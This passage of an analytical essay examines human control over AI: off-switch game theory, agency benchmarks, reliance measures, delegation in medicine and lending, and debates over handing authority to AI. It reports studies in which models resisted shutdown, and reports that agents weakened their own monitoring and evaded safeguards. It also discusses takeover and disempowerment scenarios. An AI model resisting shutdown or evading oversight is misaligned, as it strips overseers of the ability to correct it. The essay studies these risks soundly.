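If the assistant always asks but cannot describe the code, the user should refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about new-version code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So even when the assistant wants exactly what the user wants and the user is perfectly rational, the assistant has a reason to run some code without asking her.

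If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could always make the right decision and the average would be 2. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited amount can make the assistant defer less often. A designer who wants to keep people in control therefore can't rely on the payoff alone.

The most serious objection is that errors in the robot's reward function can remove its incentive to obey, as Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of assistance game.) Suppose a programmer's error makes the robot certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −6. Then *p* is 1 and the robot treats any veto as the judge's mistake, so the off switch would fail when people most need it. Carey suggests looking for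 systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. I think the risk of such programming errors is the best reason to keep hard rules like the stop rule, even in a system designed to defer.

A robot that learns enough can reach the same certainty without any error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the incentive to defer disappears once the robot knows what the action is worth. If it really does know, the person loses control but no payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might also disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring to them.

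In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that substantial extra assumptions and evidence are needed to show that it is hard to design a competent agent that people could shut down before it caused a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever disgusting thing it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent with some concern for people should respond to an urgent request to stop, because the request is evidence that something is badly wrong. This is the main lesson of the off-switch game, and Thorstad argues that responding in this way requires much less than perfect agreement between the agent's goals and ours.

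The experimental evidence he reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When told to allow shutdown, the OpenAI models avoided it 2 per cent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. A Google DeepMind team found that clearer instructions stopped three leading models from avoiding shutdown. But nobody had proved anything mathematically about these models, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

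Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents perform worse. One is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect two. An indifferent agent chooses between them at random and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 100 coins, it would still choose the short run half the time.

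### Words that resist definition

The stop rule works because engineers can define "halted". For a robot arm, it can mean that every motor is at rest. For the mortgage program, it can mean that no letter leaves the bank and no file changes. These definitions take some thought, but engineers can then use a sensor or a log to check whether the system has halted.

An engineer could correctly write G(approve → understood) to require that the officer understands every application she approves, but the program needs something it can observe to decide when "understood" is true. It could prompt her for the main reason behind the score, but she could copy the answer from the screen without understanding the application. Serafini and colleagues' definition of explanation raises the same difficulty because it depends on what the recipient finds understandable and acceptable.

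They concede that relevance is also hard to define formally, even though their definition of an action depends on it. Granting someone a mortgage is clearly relevant to her. The relevance of a household robot plugging itself in to charge is less obvious, but if it drains the home's solar battery, the owner may be unable to cook dinner. An engineer listing the robot's relevant effects in advance would probably miss this one.

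In an assistance game, the payoff *R* covers everything that matters to the person, so nobody has to list those things. But the designer still has to choose whose payoff it is. A mortgage assistant that shared only the loan officer's goals could defer to her on every decision and still help her turn away applicants from a neighbourhood she dislikes. To include the applicants' interests in *R*, the designer would have to decide how much weight to give them relative to the bank's. Assistance games roughly capture the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to people's reasons. They don't capture tracing, because no symbol in the game represents a person who understands the system and is accountable for what it does.

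## How can a finished system be tested?

A proof covers only what someone has expressed in a formula. An evaluator has to test the finished product to find out whether a loan officer understands the applications she approves, or still forms her own judgement of them. The evaluator can watch people use the AI or, for much less money, give it standard questions and grade its answers.

### A benchmark for human agency

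The most ambitious test of this kind comes from Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape her own future deliberately, by acting on the world around her. From theories of agency in several fields they derived six behaviours that a chatbot should show:

- Ask clarifying questions: the user wants a recommendation but leaves out an obviously essential fact.
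- Avoid value manipulation: the user has a harmless but odd value, such as a passion for palindromes, and must choose between it and something most people would prefer.
- Correct misinformation: the user pastes in a paragraph with one false statement and asks for nothing.
- Defer important decisions: the user wants the chatbot to make a major life decision and promises to act on it.
- Encourage learning: the user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a problem without the answer.
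- Maintain social boundaries: the user proposes that the chatbot become, for instance, a boyfriend or a financial adviser.

For each of the six behaviours, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate questions from written instructions, a few examples and a randomly chosen theme. It then rated the questions for quality, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. Software sorted these into 500 clusters of similar questions and picked the most central one from each, leaving 500 questions per behaviour and 3,000 in total.

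Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers. Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault on a list. In one example, a statistics student wants to work out why a measure of fit gets worse as she adds variables. One chatbot suggested adding random variables to a small dataset and watching what happened, and it kept all ten points. Another explained the reason. It lost seven points for giving the answer, five for leaving the student nothing to think about, four for asking no guiding questions and two for not helping her continue learning. These deductions add up to 18 points, so it scored zero.

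The researchers tested 25 models. Averaging the scores by developer gives these percentages:

| Behaviour | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 28.4 | 27.4 | 8.9 | 55.9 | 4.0 |
| Avoid value manipulation | 25.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Correct misinformation | 44.8 | 45.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 25.9 |
| Defer important decisions | 59.5 | 26.1 | 42.5 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
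| Encourage learning | 37.3 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 28.0 |
| Maintain social boundaries | 56.7 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 27.0 |
| All six | 42.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 28.6 |

Anthropic's models had the highest average score overall but the lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The averages are a rough guide, because they cover eight models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, some from 2024, but only two from xAI, both from 2025. Among the newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 (53.4) and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering (52.7) practically tied.

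Newer models sometimes did worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 for social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 13 and 24. The company evidently knew how to build a chatbot that declines to act as a user's romantic partner, but its later models usually didn't decline.

All 25 models are now old. Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3, while the other seven, from OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers, scored between 31 and 44. The leading developers have released newer models since then. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a separate but related benchmark, varies how much a person takes part in an AI agent's work and measures the effect on results such as task success and safety.

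The later run also tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it. One prompt instructed the models to support the user's autonomy, and another instructed them to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. Every model scored higher with the first. The gap was widest for deferring important decisions, at 30 points on average. A model with a good score may therefore behave differently if a company instructs it to be direct, so the company should test the model with its own instructions in place.

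### Can a model grade agency?

Three other models regraded the answers from 20 of the chatbots and mostly agreed with OpenAI's o3. Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the ranking of the chatbots hardly changed. The o3 model also does not seem to have inflated its own score, which was a middling 34.7.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. o3's agreement with their average grade was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 predicts a group's average grade better than a randomly chosen person does. This is decent evidence that a model can apply the list of faults consistently, but much weaker evidence that the list measures agency, because all the graders worked from the same list.

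The test for value manipulation can penalise open advice that most people wouldn't call manipulation. Suppose a user who loves palindromes has to choose between a flat at number 121 and a cheaper, larger one at number 120. A chatbot loses points for steering her towards number 120, though a good friend might well mention the money. Anthropic's low score may mean that its models argue with eccentric users, which is a less serious fault than covertly changing what somebody values. The test excludes political and religious values because they involve trade-offs between different people's well-being, so it leaves out the cases where manipulation would matter most.

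Some of the other behaviours depend on assumptions that may not last. The test for deferring decisions is based on the assumption that nobody should rely on a chatbot for an important decision after one short exchange, and the researchers accept that views about how people should relate to AI may change. They also chose behaviours partly because software could test them, and dropped "acknowledge limitations" because models' limits were changing too fast for anyone to agree on them.

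For a human-centred product, the biggest omission is control over actions. None of the six behaviours concerns whether a person can stop an AI agent, undo what it did or find out why. Each test also consists of a single message from a simulated user. The people in the study graded answers, and nobody measured whether a high-scoring chatbot left its users with more agency. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from trying to maximise the score.

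### Measuring reliance

To learn what people do with an AI's advice, an evaluator has to give them cases with known answers. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its users respond like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users follow the advice | 72 | 12 |
| Users reject the advice | 8 | 8 |

Suppose an AI gives good advice in 80 of 100 cases, and its users accept 90 per cent of the good advice and 60 per cent of the bad. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the second figure, because users who never learn that they followed bad advice have no reason to complain. Overall accuracy would not reveal it either. If each case has two possible answers, the users get 80 right by accepting 72 good recommendations and rejecting 8 bad ones, and the AI alone would also have got 80 right.

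Even the 60 per cent is ambiguous, because people may follow wrong advice that matches what they already thought. Suppose two groups of users give their own answers before seeing the AI's, and the AI is wrong in 20 cases. The first group starts with the same wrong answer as the AI in ten of them and abandons a right answer for the AI's in only two. The second group starts with the right answer in all 20 and abandons it in 12. Both groups follow 60 per cent of the bad advice, but the advice causes six times as many errors in the second group.

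In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that distinguish these cases. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI wrongly contradicts them. It is 8/10, or 80 per cent, in the first group and 8/20, or 40 per cent, in the second. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right. Suppose the first group began with wrong answers in 30 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and kept eight of them. Its relative AI reliance would be 22/30, or 73 per cent.

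*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in ways like these, about half of them using Schemmer's approach. The review found that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since someone may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. All but two of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the measures are better established than any particular result for professionals.

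The choice of test cases can change the result a great deal. In the question-answering games in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 1.7 per cent of the time, but the figure rose above 10 per cent when both of their AIs gave the same wrong answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that the set-up also matters. Students discussed five difficult questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. In one experiment, the chatbot was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. On the fifth question, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave way to the previously reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and to the unreliable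 one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

An evaluator who tells participants the right answer after each case may therefore make a product look safer than it will be in a bank, where officers seldom learn the right answer. A chatbot also needs to be tested in conversation, not just through its bare recommendations, because in the same experiment a one-line hint changed people's final answers 17 per cent of the time and a conversation changed them 42 per cent of the time. The students' opinions were a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they rated a chatbot that had been wrong in all four conversations as less likely to be mistaken than one that had been wrong in half.

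All of these measures depend on there being a right answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines how people rely on AI for subjective personal questions. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, an evaluator cannot grade her decision to take the advice as right or wrong, so has to look at how much of the thinking she did herself.

### Two broader proposals

A framework published in the National Science Review in 2026 would score a team of people and AI on task performance, mental alignment and human engagement. Task performance is by far the best tested of these on people, and the latest pooled results on how people perform with AI draw on 420 papers. Engagement needs its own score because task results alone would not show whether an officer was approving every recommendation without reading it.

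*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight measures of whether a personal agent that accompanies someone for months or years preserves that person's agency. Such an agent might notice that an older user has missed a dose of medicine. Another reminder is the right response if the user forgot the dose, but not if they refused it because of side effects.

| Measure | What an evaluator could record |
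|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent offers alternatives and accepts a refusal |
| Contestability | How long a correction takes, and whether it changes later behaviour |
| Informed decisions | Whether the user can explain the recommendation and its risks |
| Capability | How well the user does the task without the agent |
| Dependence | Whether she makes fewer attempts by herself |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can review and undo the agent's actions |
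| Consent | Whether the agent respects limits on what it may remember or infer |
| Relationships | Whether it encourages contact with other people |

Evaluators would collect evidence from single interactions, whole episodes such as one decision, and long-term use. They would also compare the user with and without the agent, or compare an agent that acts directly with one that asks first. They would count severe failures separately from the average. This is sensible because an agent that behaves perfectly for 999 days and makes an irreversible payment without permission on the thousandth would otherwise score 99.9 per cent.

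Ding and colleagues do not report testing the eight measures on people, and their benchmark for personal agents is still a proposal. Other studies have measured some of the same things. In the maths trial in Turkey, researchers measured capability by taking the chatbot away and setting an exam. Dependence will be harder to score, because someone who relies on a reliable agent to remind her to take her pills may be giving up a skill she has no reason to keep.

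### What a single session misses

Rare harms are the easiest to miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to have AI classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, a trial with 100 conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any cases.

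Some of what they found also takes time to develop. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages across 50 to 100 exchanges and seemed to send them with little change. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In conversations that users rated, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that monitored only satisfaction could therefore mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

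Monitoring also has limits. Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations and usually could not tell what the user did next, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations and uses a model to rate, on a five-step scale, how much control the person kept. The middle step is an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone, but a transcript cannot establish that the pair did better because it does not record how well each would have done without the other.

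The bank could combine the two approaches. Its logs would show how often officers overrule the mortgage program and how long they spend on each file, but not when they should have overruled it. So each month the bank could add a few old applications with known outcomes to their ordinary work, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and make sure no letters go out to those applicants. Officers would know about the practice but not which files were tests. If they caught most of the wrong recommendations in January and few in December, the bank would have found a decline that it could not have detected from its logs or a trial before launch.

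## Should people keep the final say where AI does better?

Suppose the monthly tests show that the officers' overrides cause more mistakes than they correct, as pooled experiments suggest can easily happen when the AI is stronger than the person. The bank's managers could take the veto away. Whether they should depends partly on what "the final say" means, because the phrase covers three powers that people often run together:

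- deciding each case: an officer approves or refuses every application;
- setting the rules: managers, regulators and lawmakers choose what the program may consider, and how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a bad loan;
- taking the power back: somebody can withdraw the program and have people decide again.

The bank could let the program decide every application while people still set its rules and could withdraw it. People who want machines to decide usually mean individual cases, while those who object are often thinking of the rules, or of a future in which nobody can withdraw the machine.

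### What a doctor's veto can cost

The case for delegation is strongest where mistakes kill people. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that play the members of a medical team. Starting from a patient's first complaint, they ask questions, order tests and argue over possible diagnoses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses:

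| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

If the emergency figures held in a real hospital, relying on these doctors instead of the system would mean 335 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Letting a doctor overrule the system would be much better, but could still do harm, as the loan officer's overrides can. A doctor who corrected a quarter of the system's roughly 197 mistakes per 1,000 patients would still increase the number of wrong diagnoses if she also replaced more than about 6 per cent of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

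Nobody has yet shown that the figures would hold in a hospital. The exchanges took place in writing and drew on old records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that when a record lacked an answer, the software supplying the information could generate one. The emergency cases all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and none involved patients who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the other reference diagnoses are probably wrong too. The researchers scored diagnoses and did not follow what happened to patients.

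The doctors also worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that complex cases usually go to specialists or teams, who took no part. Margondai and colleagues noted that doctors in a preliminary version could not use search engines and averaged 20 per cent. Microsoft has since dealt with that complaint by allowing reference materials, and the doctors did better but still got fewer than half as many cases right as the AI. The result also does not depend on Microsoft's orchestration, since GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 per cent of the complex cases right. Specialists might narrow or close the gap. A planned study with a Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to the system directly, should give a better idea of its size.

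A supporter of delegation can therefore argue that a hospital that insists on the doctor's veto harms patients, and that some die as a result. The veto may also give people little control. According to the Straits Times column on the final say, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. If the senior engineer has no time to read the changes, the approval adds only a delay and somebody to blame. The column concludes that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, presumably because people who believe in the veto stop looking for other protection.

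People also rely on machines they don't understand. Few patients with a pacemaker could explain when it sends a pulse, and no doctor approves each pulse. The comparison with AI is fair, but a pacemaker does one narrow job that engineers have tested thoroughly, and the patient can find out who made it. The comparison supports letting AI decide the kinds of cases in which somebody has checked its record, but not letting it choose what medicine should aim at.

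The patient still has a choice to make even when the diagnosis is perfect. An operation might offer a good chance of two more years of life and a 10 per cent chance of dying during surgery. A better AI system can make those estimates more accurate, but whether to have the operation depends on what the patient wants to do with the two years and how much the risk frightens her.

### Someone to answer, and a way to correct

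Pope Leo XIV made the argument from responsibility to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks leaving people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). A patient with a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can explain it, compensate her and change the procedure. That person need not have made the diagnosis, just as the head of a bus company answers for the brakes without having fitted them. Making a doctor sign diagnoses she cannot check would only put her in the moral crumple zone. The argument therefore mainly supports human authority over which system the hospital uses and on what terms.

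Leo went further about decisions that affect human life, freedom and the use of force, saying they must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". A diagnosis affects human life, so if he meant that a doctor must approve each one, his rule could lead to deaths. But if oversight can mean checking the system's record, deciding where to use it and stopping it when necessary, a hospital could follow the rule and still delegate diagnoses. The rest of the speech somewhat supports this broader reading. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he thought the principles were already known and the most urgent need was for institutions to put them into practice. He left less room on weapons, repeating his call for a ban on lethal autonomous ones.

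Another reason for human authority is that an AI system's goal may be wrong, in which case a good score can be misleading. A mortgage program that predicts repayment very well may favour borrowers who will go without heating to keep up their payments, and no test that counts repayments will reveal this. AI agents may also interfere with the means of correcting them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. Earlier in the year, other OpenAI agents got round safeguards during testing and attacked outside systems, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Designing an agent to defer to people helps only up to a point, since in the off-switch game even a well-meaning robot stops deferring once it is confident enough.

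To correct a system, people have to be able to see what it does, stop it and change it, but they do not have to decide every case. Suppose the program makes 10,000 decisions, and one in 50 has the problem with heating. If officers pick 200 at random and talk to the borrowers a year later, they have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. They still have to recognise the problem, which is a good reason to choose officers who know how to judge a loan.

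### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 over whether AI should also take over the rules, though neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, named a rival. Altman said early in the month that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Wang wrote in a 22 November essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

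On 25 November the news site Axios linked their remarks to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It cited people familiar with internal discussions and reported a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the reported view as a belief that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

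Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if the claim is true. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

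He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks can save many lives, but that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly. He also thinks researchers should be careful about relying on AI for AI safety work, because they may not be able to trust the results. People may also want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better. He added that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

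The Straits Times report sets this post beside two of his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would want to hand decisions over to AI where lives and safety are at stake. That fits his distinction, since a hospital can let AI make a diagnosis without anyone letting AI run the government. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. That prediction is harder to reconcile with the post, although he could have made it without wanting it to come true.

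Amodei's argument about legitimacy strongly supports having people set the rules, but it gives much weaker support to the officer's veto. Applicants did not elect her, and she works for the bank, so her power to overrule the program gives them no more say over how banks lend. They gain more say when legislators they can vote out pass a law on what the program may consider.

The view that Axios described deserves more serious consideration than it got in the quarrel. Wang himself wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Anyone who is sure control will fail could reasonably prefer a careful handover, on terms people have chosen, to a struggle they expect to lose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea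 is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

The claim that people will inevitably lose control is weak, because the outcome depends partly on what companies decide to build and how fast. If people handed over control permanently and the AI's goals turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct them. Keeping control for too long might mean some deaths that a more capable AI could have prevented, but people could still hand over control later.

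### How authority could drain away

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but less clear as tasks accumulate. Suppose a government uses AI to assess benefit claims, then to draft the rules for assessing them, then to advise ministers on which draft to accept. Each is a separate task, but after ten years the ministers may still sign everything and no longer be able to explain why the rules are as they are.

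Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, without any AI system seizing power. They give two reasons why all three now serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and all three depend on people to function. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of America's GDP for over a century, and a state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and governments taxed AI companies instead, that reason would weaken.

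Competition pushes companies to stop having people check every decision, because a company that does so will be slower than one that does not and may lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from one part of society to another. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, for example, but the companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion.

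People might not notice that they were losing control of the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose they control 95 per cent of an economy worth 100 units. If their income doubles from 95 to 190 over some decades while the economy grows to 1,900, they are twice as well off but control only a tenth of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which the researchers think could plausibly end in human extinction.

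*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, and objects that such accounts leave out mechanisms and assume uninterrupted technological progress. The first objection is only partly fair, because competition is a good mechanism for the early steps, though the later ones are less well supported. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, so people can lose their economic usefulness and keep their political power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no society has yet had to manage without workers. That is true, but it also means that nobody has evidence of what would happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* shows that authority could be hard to recover but gives little idea of how likely that is.

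It also makes the three powers harder to keep apart. If officers stop deciding cases, the bank will eventually have no officers, and its right to withdraw the program will be of little use. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this can start early, since people stop learning a job once they expect AI to take it. The bank can prevent this by having officers keep deciding some cases, even if they make more mistakes than the program. If the program gets 5 per cent of applications wrong and officers get 10 per cent wrong, having officers decide 500 of the 10,000 applications adds about 25 mistakes. Practice on old applications would avoid those mistakes, but the bank may not keep employing officers who have no real work.

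The arguments bear on the three powers like this:

| Argument | Deciding each case | Setting the rules | Taking the power back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost lives and money | Favours AI where it has a better record | Little bearing | Favours AI only if keeping the power is costly |
| A nominal veto protects nobody | Favours AI, or a veto that works | Little bearing | A warning against a switch nobody can use |
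| People already rely on machines they cannot follow | Favours AI for narrow tasks | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Someone must answer for a decision | Weakly favours people | Favours people | Favours people |
| The governed have a claim to decide | Favours people over their own lives | Strongly favours people | Strongly favours people |
| The system's goals may be wrong | Favours people checking a sample | Favours people | Strongly favours people |
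| Lost authority may be hard to recover | Favours people deciding some cases | Favours people | Strongly favours people |

### Who decides in war?

Military decisions test this division, because no one can undo a strike. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi had said much the same at the White House in September.

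VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. The word "involved" covers both a general who approves a campaign and leaves an AI system to pick a thousand targets, and an officer who approves each target after looking at it for a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

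The two countries had been more precise two years earlier. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, and not AI, must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The White House put this in its published account of their meeting, and an official Chinese summary included similar wording (Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). That statement had no means of enforcement either, but it specified the decision that people must keep. The usual case against a human veto is also weak for this decision, because no AI system has a record of good decisions about nuclear war that a person could make worse, and such decisions are rare enough for a person to make every one.
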